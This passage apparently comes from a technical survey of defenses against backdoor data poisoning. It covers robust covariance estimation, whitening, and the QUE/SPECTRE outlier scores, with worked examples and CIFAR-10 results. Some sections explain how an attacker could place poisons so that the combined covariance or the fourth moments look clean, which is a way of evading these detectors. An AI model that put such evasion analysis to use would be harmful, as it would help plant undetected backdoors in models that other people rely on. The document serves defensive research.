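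A defender can reduce the dimension before whitening by projecting the data onto the k leading principal directions, so that k replaces d in both aspect ratios. Suppose the defender keeps 100 of the 512 directions in the 1/j example and still has 1,024 trusted samples. The threshold falls from 3.48 to 1.48, and the attack with 25 poisons becomes an outlier again, with a sample eigenvalue near 2.57, above the edge of 2.21. This calculation treats the 100 directions as fixed in advance, but a defender would have to estimate them. Projection also removes any part of the poison outside the directions kept. If the same 25 poisons were displaced along the 150th direction, projection would remove their displacement entirely, however many trusted samples the defender had.

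Prior knowledge about the structure of Σ_c can also replace trusted samples. Leeb and Romanov list covariances that can be estimated consistently from far fewer samples: a sparse covariance, one with a sparse inverse, one that depends only on the distance between coordinates, and more generally any covariance whose eigenvectors are known. In that last case, the defender only has to estimate one variance per direction. Maillard and Goldt did this in their experiment with photographs, where they whitened in a basis fixed in advance by dividing each Fourier coefficient by its standard deviation. A hidden layer has no obvious basis of this sort, because its coordinates are typically correlated in ways that depend on the training run.

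The literature on whitening also uses "shrinkage" for an operation on the whitened data instead of the covariance estimate. Gavish and colleagues whiten the data matrix with S_m and compute its singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the sample eigenvalues. They then set to zero every singular value that is not clearly above the edge of the bulk, reduce the others by a factor that corrects for noise, and undo the whitening. They derive the factor that minimizes the mean squared error of the reconstructed signal. It differs from the best factor for whitening with the exact covariance because S_m adds its own noise.

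Shrinking the singular values is less useful for detecting poison than for recovering a signal, because it leaves the singular vectors unchanged. With a single outlier, the samples are therefore ranked in the same order of suspicion as before. Shrinkage can matter when there are several triggers, because it determines how much weight each outlying direction gets in a combined score. It also requires m ≥ d, so it doesn't help a defender who has only a few trusted samples. A defender who has none must estimate the clean covariance from the suspect data, including any poison it contains.

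## Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

The simplest estimate is the sample covariance S of all the suspect data, but whitening with S removes the poison's signal along with the anisotropy. The whitened data has covariance S^(−1/2)SS^(−1/2) = I, so every direction has variance 1, including the poison's, and there is no unique top eigenvector. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) uses this in a counterexample. After such whitening, PCA picks an arbitrary direction, which in high dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to the poison.

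Statisticians call this masking. The outliers distort the estimate of the covariance, and the distorted estimate then makes the outliers look ordinary.

### How much separation masking removes

If both groups have the same covariance, so that Σ = Σ_c + ρ(1 − ρ)ΔΔᵀ, we can calculate the loss exactly. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a rank-one change, yields

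Σ⁻¹ = Σ_c⁻¹ − ρ(1 − ρ)Σ_c⁻¹ΔΔᵀΣ_c⁻¹ / (1 + ρ(1 − ρ)s),

where s is again ΔᵀΣ_c⁻¹Δ. Multiplying by Δᵀ on the left and Δ on the right gives the squared distance after whitening with Σ:

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = s − ρ(1 − ρ)s²/(1 + ρ(1 − ρ)s) = s/(1 + ρ(1 − ρ)s).

In the 1/j example, with 125 poisons among 5,125 samples, s is about 210 and ρ(1 − ρ)s is 5. The squared distance therefore falls by a factor of 6, to 35. The squared norm of a whitened clean sample in 512 dimensions averages about 512, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32, so a poisoned sample's squared norm is only about one standard deviation above average. If the defender removed the 187 samples with the largest norms, fewer than 30 of them would be poisoned. With the true clean covariance, the same rule would catch nearly all 125.

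Moving the poison further away barely changes this. As s grows, the squared distance approaches 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is 42 at this poison share. Adding more poison lowers the limit, to 11 at a 10% share.

Masking does less damage in fewer dimensions, because the squared norms of clean samples vary less. If the defender kept 60 directions, including the poison's, the standard deviation of the squared norm would be 11, and the poison would be about three standard deviations above average. This is probably why Hayase and colleagues, who reduce the dimension first, still removed some of the poison when they whitened with the sample covariance.

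### A filter based on fourth moments

SPECTRE uses the estimator developed in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017). Whitening with the combined covariance sets the variance to 1 in every direction, but it does not fix the fourth moment. A Gaussian variable with variance 1 has a fourth moment of 3. If a few distant points account for most of the variance, the fourth moment is much larger, because the fourth power gives distant points far more weight than the square does.

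The procedure runs as follows, with ε for the share of corrupted samples that it has to tolerate.

1. Split the samples into pairs, subtract one member of each pair from the other and divide by √2. The unknown mean cancels, and the covariance stays the same.
2. Compute the covariance Σ′ of these differences and whiten them with it. If any whitened difference y has a squared norm above a constant times d log n, discard it and repeat this step.
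3. Consider all polynomials p(y) = yᵀAy − tr(A), where A is a symmetric matrix. Find the one whose variance in the data is largest compared with its variance for Gaussian data, which is 2‖A‖_F². (The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.)
4. If this ratio is below 1 + Cε log²(1/ε) for some constant C, stop and return Σ′.
5. Otherwise, evaluate the polynomial on every difference and find a distance from the median beyond which there are more values than clean data should produce. Discard the differences beyond it and return to step 2.
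6. Whiten the original samples with the final Σ′ and estimate their mean with a similar filter, which projects onto the top eigenvector instead of evaluating a polynomial.

Step 2 removes only gross outliers. In the 1/j example, d log n is about 4,000, while the poisoned differences have squared norms near 530, so step 2 leaves them in and steps 3 to 5 have to deal with them.

Of the 2,562 pairs in the example, about 122 contain one clean and one poisoned sample. Their differences are displaced by Δ/√2 to one side or the other, which is about 10 clean standard deviations. Let u be the poison's direction after whitening with Σ′, π = 2ρ(1 − ρ) the share of mixed pairs, and q = ρ(1 − ρ)s. If the clean data is Gaussian, the fourth moment along u exceeds 3 by

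(q/(1 + q))² (1/π − 3).

With q = 5 and π = 4.8%, the excess is 12.5, so the fourth moment is 15.5. The polynomial (uᵀy)² − 1, which corresponds to A = uuᵀ, therefore has 7.25 times the variance it would have for Gaussian data. The value of (uᵀy)² is around 17 for the mixed pairs and rarely above 2 for the others, so discarding every pair with a value above 2 removes the mixed pairs, and the next Σ′ is essentially the clean covariance. One or two pairs consist of two poisoned samples, but their displacements cancel, so they don't distort the estimate.

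A general matrix A can combine several directions, so one polynomial can respond to several triggers at once.

The cut-off in step 5 needs tuning. The version that Diakonikolas and colleagues analyze never sets it below 10 log(1/ε), which is 30 at ε = 5%. On the same scale, the mixed pairs in the example have values of about 12, so the filter would keep them all. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found that a naive implementation often removed no outliers. They instead searched for a cut-off that discards between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. This greatly improved the accuracy, but there is no proof that it works in general.

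Step 3 also requires a lot of computation. It amounts to finding the top eigenvector of a matrix with d² rows and d² columns, which would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries for d = 4,096. Hayase and colleagues avoid storing this matrix by computing only its products with vectors. Each product takes time proportional to nd², and they report a speedup of several orders of magnitude.

### The guarantee and the number of samples it requires

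Suppose the clean data is Gaussian and the number of samples is at least of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, the estimate Σ̂ satisfies

‖Σ_c^(−1/2)Σ̂Σ_c^(−1/2) − I‖_F = O(ε log(1/ε)).

The error is relative to Σ_c, so the bound covers low-variance directions as well as high-variance ones, however anisotropic the clean data is. At ε = 5%, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15, so in the worst direction the estimated variance would be off by about 15% times an unknown constant. The guarantee holds against an adversary who inspects all the samples and replaces a fraction ε of them with arbitrary points.

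The error rate follows from the stopping rule. To change the variance along some direction by η, a share ε of corrupted samples must have an average squared displacement of η/ε. These samples then add at least ε(η/ε)² = η²/ε to the fourth moment. The filter stops only when the excess fourth moment is below about ε log²(1/ε), so η can be at most about ε log(1/ε).

The sample requirement comes from chance fluctuations in the fourth moments. There are d(d + 1)/2 quadratic terms, and the filter searches over all their combinations for the largest variance. If we treat these terms as ordinary features, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives a rough estimate of how large that variance gets without poison. For 512 dimensions and 2,562 pairs, there are 131,328 terms, and the edge of the bulk is near 67. The poison's polynomial has a variance of 7.25, so it does not stand out. After projection onto 60 directions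 that include the poison's, the edge falls to 3.4 and the polynomial's sample variance is about 8, so the filter would find it. The guarantee requires fluctuations smaller than ε, which takes about 2d²/ε² samples by the same calculation.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires d²/ε² samples. That is 6.7 billion for d = 4,096 and ε = 5%, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean pictures. Hayase and colleagues therefore project the data onto a much smaller number of principal directions before estimating the covariance. The theorem still doesn't apply after this projection, because 5,250 samples are enough for at most three dimensions.

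The filter works with fewer samples than the theorem requires, at least on synthetic data. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it in 10 to 100 dimensions with 5% corruption and 200 samples per dimension. In the largest case they used 20,000 samples, whereas d²/ε² would be 4 million. In the higher dimensions, the filter's error was only about 10⁻⁴ larger than that of the covariance computed from the clean samples alone. However, the clean data was Gaussian, and memory limits prevented tests above 100 dimensions.

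### Evidence that efficient algorithms need many samples

Part of the d² requirement applies even to clean data. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has 8.4 million free entries, and estimating all of them to a small total error takes about d² samples. Whitening only needs the variance in each direction to be roughly right, which for clean data takes a number of samples proportional to d.

With poison in the data, the number of samples needed depends on computing time. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) studies algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages of functions of a single sample. This class includes PCA, moment methods and most other standard techniques. The paper proves that, to estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of 2, any such algorithm needs either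 nearly d² samples or a running time that grows exponentially in a power of d. Slow algorithms exist that need only about d samples. In 4,096 dimensions, d² is 16.8 million, more than 3,000 times the size of a CIFAR-10 class.

The same paper shows that if the attacker can delete clean samples as well as add poisoned ones, an error of ε log(1/ε) is essentially the best an efficient algorithm of this type can achieve. If the attacker only adds samples, an error of order ε is possible in reasonable time. A dirty-label attack only adds samples to the target class, but a clean-label attack may alter existing pictures of that class, which also removes clean samples. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (2026) cites a newer procedure by Novikov whose bound is also of order ε log(1/ε).

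These results are for the worst case, which includes poison shares of order 1/log d. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) describes an efficient algorithm that needs close to the minimum number of samples if the poison share ε is far below 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions 1/√d is 1.6%, so attacks with a few dozen poisons per class could meet this condition. The algorithm would still need at least on the order of d samples, which a class of 5,000 hardly provides in 4,096 dimensions, but it might let a defender keep several hundred directions.

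### Poison that leaves the combined covariance unremarkable

The hard cases behind these lower bounds are distributions that look Gaussian in every direction but one. For a simple version with the numbers from the 1/j example, suppose the clean variance is 1/6 along one direction and 1 along all the others, and the attacker places 125 poisons 5.9 units away along that direction. The poisons add a variance of 5/6 there, so the combined covariance is exactly the identity.

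Clean isotropic data has the same covariance as this poisoned dataset, so no method that uses only the mean and covariance of the combined data can tell the two apart, even with unlimited samples. This is true even though the poison is 14.5 clean standard deviations away. More generally, the combined covariance alone can never determine Σ_c, because subtracting a suitable rank-one term from it in any direction leaves another valid covariance. A defender therefore needs a further assumption about the clean data, and the filter relies on that data having Gaussian fourth moments.

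An attacker could try to match the fourth moment too. A single group of poisons with the same covariance as the clean data matches it when the group makes up 21% of the class, since π is then 1/3 and the excess is zero. That is far more poison than recent attacks use. At a share of 2.4%, the attacker could split the poison into two groups on opposite sides of the clean mean, but a short calculation shows that the groups could be only about 2.4 clean standard deviations from the mean. At that distance they overlap with the clean data and have little effect on the covariance.

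Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart extend the idea to higher moments. If the data's distribution along the hidden direction matches a Gaussian in its first m moments, a moment-based detector has to estimate moments of order m + 1, of which there are about d^(m+1). Random projections don't help, because nearly all of them are extremely close to Gaussian.

### Assumptions that real representations break

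The filter treats any departure from Gaussian fourth moments as contamination, but hidden layers don't produce Gaussian data. A class of deer pictures may contain a small cluster of unusual ones, perhaps close-ups, whose representations lie far from the rest. The filter can't distinguish this cluster from poison. If it discards these pictures, the estimated variance in their direction is too small, so whitening exaggerates their distance from the rest and the defense is likely to flag them.

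Diakonikolas and colleagues saw this in genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, to which they added artificial noise. The top two principal components of the clean data resemble a map of Europe. Filtering largely recovered the map but also removed real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data.

*SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) notes that for general distributions with light tails in every direction, no estimator can keep the Frobenius error independent of the dimension. Doing so also requires a bound on the variance of quadratic polynomials. Without this bound, a weaker guarantee for each direction separately is still possible.

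A power-law spectrum is not a problem by itself, because the filter first whitens with Σ′, which cancels the clean eigenvalues, as whitening with trusted samples does.

Heavy tails are a bigger problem. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the samples have them in the lower principal directions, which whitening gives the same weight as the leading ones. One clean pair that differs by 14 standard deviations raises the fourth moment along the direction of that difference about as much as the 122 mixed pairs raise it along theirs. The filter may therefore remove clean data in its first rounds.

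Discarding one extreme point is harmless, but if the clean data is heavy-tailed along a direction, the filter can discard many points and bias the estimate. Suppose the clean data along some direction follows a Laplace distribution with variance 1, which has exponential tails and a fourth moment of 6. Trimming the outermost 5% of the samples lowers the standardized fourth moment to 3.2, where the filter might well stop, but it also lowers the variance by 39%. Whitening with this estimate gives the full clean data a variance of 1.65 along that direction, a false signal as strong as that of about 16 poisons in the 1/j example. Each additional direction like this adds another false signal.

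*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) shows that an estimator that is optimal against an adversary is also optimal for heavy-tailed contamination if the fourth moment is bounded in terms of the variance. Such a bound is not enough for the filter, because the filter compares fourth moments with their exact Gaussian values.

### Older robust estimators

Statisticians had several robust covariance estimators long before 2016. Most of them identify outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which works well in a few dimensions but poorly in hundreds.

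The minimum covariance determinant, which Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, searches for the subset of a given size whose covariance has the smallest determinant. The subset typically contains between half and three quarters of the data. With 5,250 samples in 4,096 dimensions, any such subset has fewer samples than dimensions, so every determinant is zero and the method cannot choose between subsets.

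Minimizing the covariance determinant can fail to identify the poisons even with enough samples. In the 1/j example, removing the 125 poisons divides the determinant by 6, which lowers its logarithm by 1.8, but removing the 125 samples with the largest norms, most of which are clean, lowers it by about 1.9. In 10 dimensions, with the same separation, removing the samples with the largest norms would lower the logarithm by only about 0.3, so the method would correctly remove the poisons.

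M-estimators keep every sample but give it a weight that falls with its Mahalanobis distance, and they solve for the weights and the covariance together. Tyler's version uses the weight d/|y|². When d and n are both large, the squared norms of clean samples are all close to d, so their weights are close to 1. The estimate then behaves like an ordinary sample covariance in which only the outliers have different weights. In the 1/j example, the poisons' weight settles at about 0.93, which reduces their added variance from 5 to 4.7. With the same separation in 10 dimensions, the weight would settle at about 0.06, and the poison would have little influence.

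Experiments by Diakonikolas and colleagues support this. They compared their filter with simple pruning of distant points and with a randomized search for a minimum-volume ellipsoid, a close relative of the minimum covariance determinant. The errors of pruning and the ellipsoid search grew substantially with dimension and were larger when the clean data was more anisotropic. Lai, Rao and Vempala's 2016 method, which also uses fourth moments, did much better, with an excess error between 0.1 and 2.

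### A guarantee for the whole defense

The defender needs an accurate covariance only as a step toward removing poison. Wang and colleagues give what they describe as the first theoretical justification for defenses based on robust covariance estimation. They study federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model on their own data and a central server combines the updates. Each client sends the average representation of its samples with the target label, and the server runs SPECTRE on these averages to exclude malicious clients. The analysis also covers ordinary training sets.

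They assume that clean and poisoned representations come from two Gaussian distributions, and that the poisoned variance in every direction is at most ξ times the clean variance, where ξ < 1. In the notation used here, their theorem requires a separation of

√s ≥ c_m √(log(1/ρ) + ξ)

and a number of samples of order d²/ρ³, up to logarithmic factors. If ρ is small enough, then with probability at least 9/10 the share of poison after filtering is at most a constant times ρ^m. The exponent m can be any positive integer, but a larger m needs a larger constant c_m. With m = 3, for example, a poison share of 2.4% would fall to about 0.0014% times a constant.

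After robust whitening, the clean covariance differs from the identity by up to about ρ log(1/ρ), while the poison adds a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)s along its own direction. The poison therefore dominates only if s exceeds log(1/ρ) by some constant factor, which is the condition on the separation. Because the factor ρ appears in both terms and cancels, a smaller attack needs only slightly more separation to be detectable, provided there are enough samples. The guarantee for the PCA defense, by contrast, requires a squared distance proportional to 1/ρ.

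The rest of the proof has two steps. First, the Davis-Kahan bound on eigenvector rotation implies that the squared sine of the angle between the top eigenvector and the poison's direction is at most a constant times (log(1/ρ) + ξ)²/s². Each sample is then scored by its projection onto this eigenvector. Because clean projections are nearly Gaussian, the cut-off for removing 1.5 times the expected number of poisons is at most a constant times √log(1/ρ). The poisoned projections are centered well above this cut-off and have a variance of about ξ, so only a tiny fraction falls below it.

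This is a useful explanation of why the method can work, but it covers a simpler defense than SPECTRE. The proof uses only the top eigenvector, whereas SPECTRE's quantum-entropy score combines many directions. It also assumes that there is only one poisoned group, which excludes attacks with several triggers, and that this group is less spread out than the clean one. The sample requirement is even harder to meet than the filter's, because the proof also requires an accurate covariance estimate for the poisoned group, which has only ρn members. In experiments, Wang and colleagues applied the filter to 50 clients at a time in 32 dimensions, where d²/ρ³ would be about 300,000 at a poison share of 15%.

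## Quantum-entropy scoring of whitened data

After robust whitening, each sample has k coordinates, where k is the number of dimensions the defender kept. The defender has to combine these coordinates into a single score to decide which samples to remove.

### Two simple scores

One option is to score each sample by the squared length of its whitened vector h, divided by k. This doesn't require knowing the poison's direction, but it adds up chance variation from all k coordinates. In 512 dimensions, a displacement of 5 standard deviations increases the squared length by 25 on average, but the squared length of clean samples already has a standard deviation of 32. Along the line joining their means, the clean and poisoned groups are 5 standard deviations apart and hardly overlap.

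The other option is the squared projection (v · h)², where v is the top eigenvector of the whitened data's covariance. The PCA defense uses the same score without whitening. The score excludes the noise in the other k − 1 directions, but also any displacement of the poison along them.

Suppose whitened data in 512 dimensions contains 5,000 clean samples and 125 poisons, 80 with one trigger and 45 with another. The two triggers displace their poisons by 8 standard deviations in perpendicular directions. For simplicity, assume the defender knows the covariance of this mixture exactly. The variance is then 1.98 along the first displacement, 1.56 along the second and 1 everywhere else. Removing the 187 samples with the largest squared lengths eliminates only about half of the poisons. Projection onto the top eigenvector catches all 80 poisons with the first trigger but only about one of the other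 45.

### Deriving the QUE score

Dong and colleagues avoid choosing between these scores by giving every direction a weight that increases with its variance. They collect the weights in a symmetric matrix U with no negative eigenvalues and trace 1. The eigenvectors of U are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues w₁, …, w_k are their weights. These add up to 1 because the trace (written tr), which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of the eigenvalues.

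They choose the U that maximizes

α⟨U, Σ⟩ + S(U), where S(U) = −tr(U log U).

Here Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, including the poison. The first term contains ⟨U, Σ⟩ = tr(UΣ), the weighted average of the variances along U's eigenvectors. This average is largest when all the weight is on the top eigenvector of Σ. The second term is the entropy −Σ_j w_j log w_j, which is largest when every direction has weight 1/k. The parameter α ≥ 0 sets the balance between the two terms.

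The entropy depends on the weights but not on the directions. For any given weights, the best directions are therefore those that make the average variance largest, namely the eigenvectors of Σ, with the largest weight on the largest eigenvalue. This leaves a problem in k numbers: maximize

Σ_j w_j(αλ_j − log w_j)

subject to the weights adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each w_j must equal the same constant c, so αλ_j − log w_j − 1 = c. Each w_j is then proportional to exp(αλ_j), and since the function is concave, this is the only maximum. In matrix form,

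U = exp(αΣ)/tr exp(αΣ),

where the matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of Σ and replaces each eigenvalue λ with e^λ. The QUE score of a sample is its quadratic form in U:

τ = hᵀUh = Σ_j w_j(v_j · h)².

Both simple scores are special cases of τ. At α = 0, every weight is 1/k, and τ is the squared length divided by k. As α goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the largest eigenvalue, and τ becomes the squared projection onto v if no other eigenvalue is equally large.

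QUE is short for "quantum entropy". In physics, a density matrix describes the state of a quantum system. It has the same properties as U, and S(U) is the formula for its von Neumann entropy. The score takes only this formula from quantum physics and involves no quantum computing. Here, S(U) is the Shannon entropy of the weights.

### Two ways to scale the exponent

With the exponent αΣ, the effect of α depends on how large the eigenvalues are. The outlier detector of Dong and colleagues therefore divides by the largest eigenvalue, ‖Σ‖, and uses the exponent

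αΣ/‖Σ‖.

In SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues instead use

α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1).

Both versions give the top direction an exponent of α. A direction with variance 1 has an exponent of α/‖Σ‖ in the original and 0 in SPECTRE. Subtracting I has no effect by itself, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when dividing by the trace. The versions differ because SPECTRE divides by ‖Σ‖ − 1, the top direction's excess variance, instead of ‖Σ‖.

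This difference matters most for weak signals. With α = 4 and a top eigenvalue of 1.3, the top direction gets about 2.5 times the weight of a variance-1 direction in the original version and 55 times in SPECTRE's. With a top eigenvalue of 6, as in the 1/j example with 125 poisons, the ratios are 28 in the original and 55 in SPECTRE's.

In the example with two triggers, SPECTRE's version weights the two poisoned directions 55 and 9.6 times as heavily as an ordinary one. A poisoned sample with the second trigger gets about 9.6 × 64 = 614 added to its score, before normalization, from its displacement. A clean sample would have to lie more than 3.3 standard deviations from the mean along the top direction to gain as much. Removing the 187 highest-scoring samples now catches about 124 of the 125 poisoned ones. The original version does equally well here, although its weights for the two directions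 are only 7.3 and 3.1 times that of an ordinary one.

If only one direction has excess variance, SPECTRE's version gives it 53% of the total weight for k = 50 and only 10% for k = 512. These shares understate the direction's influence on the ranking. The square of a clean coordinate has variance 2, so a direction with weight w contributes 2w² to the variance of the clean scores. Even with 10% of the weight in 512 dimensions, the top direction accounts for 85% of this variance. In the original version with a top eigenvalue of 1.3, it accounts for about 1%, and the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by squared length.

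SPECTRE's version emphasizes the top direction just as strongly when its excess variance is due to chance as when it is due to poison. With 5,000 clean samples in 60 dimensions, the largest sample eigenvalue is near 1.23, but its direction still gets 55 times the weight of a variance-1 direction. The score ranks samples even when none are poisoned, so the defender needs another way to tell whether a class contains poison.

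Errors in the robust covariance can also outweigh a weak signal. In the earlier Laplace example, the clean data had variance 1.65 along a heavy-tailed direction after whitening. Such a direction gets 12 times the weight of an ordinary one when 25 poisons produce a top eigenvalue of 2.04, but only 1.7 times the weight when 125 poisons produce a top eigenvalue of 6. With 25 poisons, a few dozen heavy-tailed directions could together outweigh the poison.

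### Choosing α

The best α depends on how the excess variance is distributed across directions. If a direction has a fraction r of the top direction's excess variance, SPECTRE gives it e^(−α(1−r)) times the top direction's weight. For r = ½, this is 37% at α = 2, 14% at α = 4 and 2% at α = 8. A small α therefore suits poison spread over many directions, and a large α suits poison concentrated in one.

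A defender rarely knows which case applies. Dong and colleagues recommend α = 4 as a rule of thumb, and Hayase and colleagues use it throughout. The exact value may not matter much. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, used QUE scores to estimate means from corrupted data and found that results differed little for α between 0.5 and 200.

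That range is surprisingly wide, probably in part because their procedure removes a few samples at a time and then recomputes the scores. Once the outliers along the top direction are gone, the next direction becomes the top one, so even with a very large α the procedure eventually reaches all of them. SPECTRE scores the samples only once, so if it misses poison in a direction with little weight, it can't find it later.

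### Why the score needs whitened data

For a fixed U, the average score of a clean sample is tr(UΣ_c). Exact whitening makes Σ_c the identity, so this average is 1 however U weights the directions, and poison can stand out in any of them. Without whitening, the average clean score is highest when U puts its weight on the directions in which clean data naturally varies most. U also gives more weight to directions with large eigenvalues, whether or not poison caused them.

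In the 1/j example, the largest clean eigenvalue before whitening is 1, and the 125 poisons produce the ninth-largest eigenvalue, 0.12. With the original exponent and α = 4, the QUE score gives the first clean direction 34 times the weight of the poison's direction, and the clean data also varies much more along that first direction. The 187 highest-scoring samples would therefore include about five poisons, roughly as many as random removal would catch. Squared length would catch about a third of the poisons, because it weights all directions equally. After whitening, the QUE score would catch all 125.

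If the defender whitens with the sample covariance of the poisoned data, no direction has excess variance afterward (masking), so the original QUE score reduces to squared length. SPECTRE's exponent becomes zero divided by zero, and in practice rounding errors would determine the weights.

Hayase and colleagues tested QUE scoring with and without whitening on real representations. In an attack with 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, it removed none of the poisoned images without whitening and 124 of them after robust whitening.

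### Faster robust mean estimation

Dong and colleagues also used the score to speed up robust mean estimation. The usual filter removes samples that lie far out along the top eigenvector, recomputes the covariance and repeats. An adversary can slow it down by spreading the outliers over d perpendicular directions, which may force about d rounds. Each round takes time proportional to nd, the size of the data, so the total time can grow as nd².

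QUE scores let the filter act on many directions in one round. The average score over all samples is tr(UΣ), and if the clean covariance is at most the identity, clean samples contribute at most about 1 to this average. When the average is much larger, most of it must come from outliers. Reducing each sample's weight in proportion to its score then removes more weight from outliers than from clean samples. In each round, the algorithm builds U from the summed covariances of earlier rounds. It needs on the order of (log d)² rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 70 rounds for d = 4,096, instead of 4,096.

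Computing U exactly would still be slow in high dimensions, so the algorithm approximates the matrix exponential with a polynomial and applies it to about log n random vectors, without storing U. Every step now takes time close to nd, so the whole algorithm does too, up to logarithmic factors.

*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (Hopkins, Li and Zhang, 2020) later showed that the filter and QUE scoring can both solve the same underlying problem. The result also covers heavy-tailed data without an adversary, and the QUE version matches the fastest known running times in both settings.

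The algorithm uses a threshold to decide when to stop, and one designed for n much larger than d can fail badly. Anderson and Phillips tested this with 500 samples in 500 dimensions, 10% of them corrupted. QUE estimated the mean with an error of 20.8, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary sample mean. The largest eigenvalue of clean data was above the threshold by chance, so the algorithm kept discarding samples until very few remained. Anderson and Phillips then used a threshold slightly above (1 + √(d/n))², the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, and the error fell to 1.04.

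SPECTRE avoids this problem because it removes a fixed number of samples. But the speedup doesn't help it much, since its slowest step is estimating the covariance. Dong and colleagues left extending their technique to covariance estimation as an open problem.

### Tests on synthetic data, text and images

Dong and colleagues tested the score as an outlier detector on three kinds of data. They measured performance by ROCAUC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen clean sample. ROCAUC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

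The synthetic data had 128 dimensions and between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. The clean samples were standard Gaussian, and the outliers formed tight clusters on both sides of the center along several coordinate axes. If outliers made up a fraction ε of the data and lay along q axes, their clusters were about √(q/ε) from the center. For ten axes and ε = 0.2, this distance is 7.1, so an outlier's squared length is about 50, compared with an average of 128 for a clean sample. Scoring by squared length therefore makes the outliers look less suspicious than the clean data. Methods based on distances to nearest neighbors also fail, because every outlier is closer to its neighbors than any clean sample is to its own.

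In the text experiment, the clean samples were the 100-dimensional GloVe embeddings of about 1,000 words from a Sherlock Holmes novel. GloVe assigns each word a fixed vector based on the words that usually appear near it. The outliers were embeddings of words from the opening paragraphs of several Wikipedia articles. Dong and colleagues whitened the data with the covariance of another section of the novel.

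The image experiment is the closest to a backdoor attack. It used the red channel of about 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 1,024 pixels per picture. About 500 pictures were outliers, split into groups that each had one randomly chosen pixel set to a fixed value. The whitening matrix came from about 5,000 other CIFAR-10 pictures. The PCA defense fails on raw pixels, but whitening them can expose a small trigger. Neighboring pixels usually have similar values, so a pixel that differs from its neighbors shifts the picture in a direction in which clean pictures vary little.

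QUE scoring did better on average than both squared length and projection onto the top eigenvector on all three datasets, over a wide range of α. The average improvement was at least one standard deviation of the results across 20 trials. On the synthetic data, the advantage over projection grew as the outliers occupied more directions, and the best α became smaller, as expected from the formula for the weights. With α = 4, the score also compared well with nearest-neighbor methods and two standard outlier detectors, but those comparisons used only three or four trials.

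The test conditions favored QUE scoring in one respect, since whitening used thousands or hundreds of clean samples from nearly the same source in two tests and wasn't needed for the synthetic data. A defender without trusted data has to use a robust estimate of the covariance, which is likely to be less accurate.

On InternetAds, an existing benchmark for outlier detection, Dong and colleagues deliberately did no whitening, and the score performed poorly.

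| Method on InternetAds | ROCAUC |
|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbors | 0.855 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.853 |
| Squared length | 0.723 |
| Isolation forest | 0.702 |
| QUE score, α = 4 | 0.626 |
| Projection onto top eigenvector | 0.539 |

Lack of whitening may explain part of this, since squared length beats QUE scoring here as it does in the unwhitened 1/j example. Dong and colleagues offer a different explanation. Outliers in this dataset can be recognized individually because they lie far from their nearest neighbors, so a method for finding groups that share a direction has no advantage.

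In further tests, they showed that the fast approximation still outperforms both simple scores in 8,192 dimensions. They also tried a form of whitening on the CIFAR-10 images that needs less computation because it rescales only the top 30% of the principal directions. It kept some of the improvement over the simple scores.

### Tests on backdoored representations

Hayase and colleagues compared five values of α on robustly whitened representations of poisoned CIFAR-10 classes. The triggers were again single altered pixels. In each case, the researchers removed 1.5 times as many samples as there were poisons. The table shows how many poisons remained.

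| Attack | Poisons | α = 0 (squared length) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ (projection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two triggers | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three triggers | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Scoring with α = 4 leaves the fewest poisons, or ties for the fewest, in every row. It improves greatly on the better simple score only in the attack with two triggers. But which simple score is better depends on the attack, and a defender who picked the wrong one would leave 118 poisons in the first case and 22 in the last.

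Projection does worst against the attack with one trigger and well against the attack with three, which is not the pattern the two-trigger example would suggest. Hayase and colleagues explain this by examining how the poisoned representations vary after whitening.

In the attack with three triggers and 62 poisons, the poisons have high variance along one direction and relatively little along the others, so only the top principal direction is useful for finding them. Squared length dilutes this direction with many others that contain mostly clean variation, as described above. The score with α = 4 gives the top direction enough weight to perform as well as projection onto it.

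In the attack with one trigger and 500 poisons, the poisoned representations vary strongly along many directions. This makes them long, so scoring by squared length identifies nearly all of them. It also leaves the top eigenvector at an angle of 35.7 degrees to the line joining the clean and poisoned means. If the two groups had the same covariance, exact whitening would align the top eigenvector with that line, so the misalignment is evidence that their covariances differ considerably.

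An angle of 35.7 degrees still preserves 81% of the distance between the means, so the angle probably doesn't account for all 118 missed poisons. The poisons' own spread along the top eigenvector likely matters too, because it can put some of them close to the clean center in that direction. Those poisons may still lie far from the center in other directions, which the QUE score also counts.

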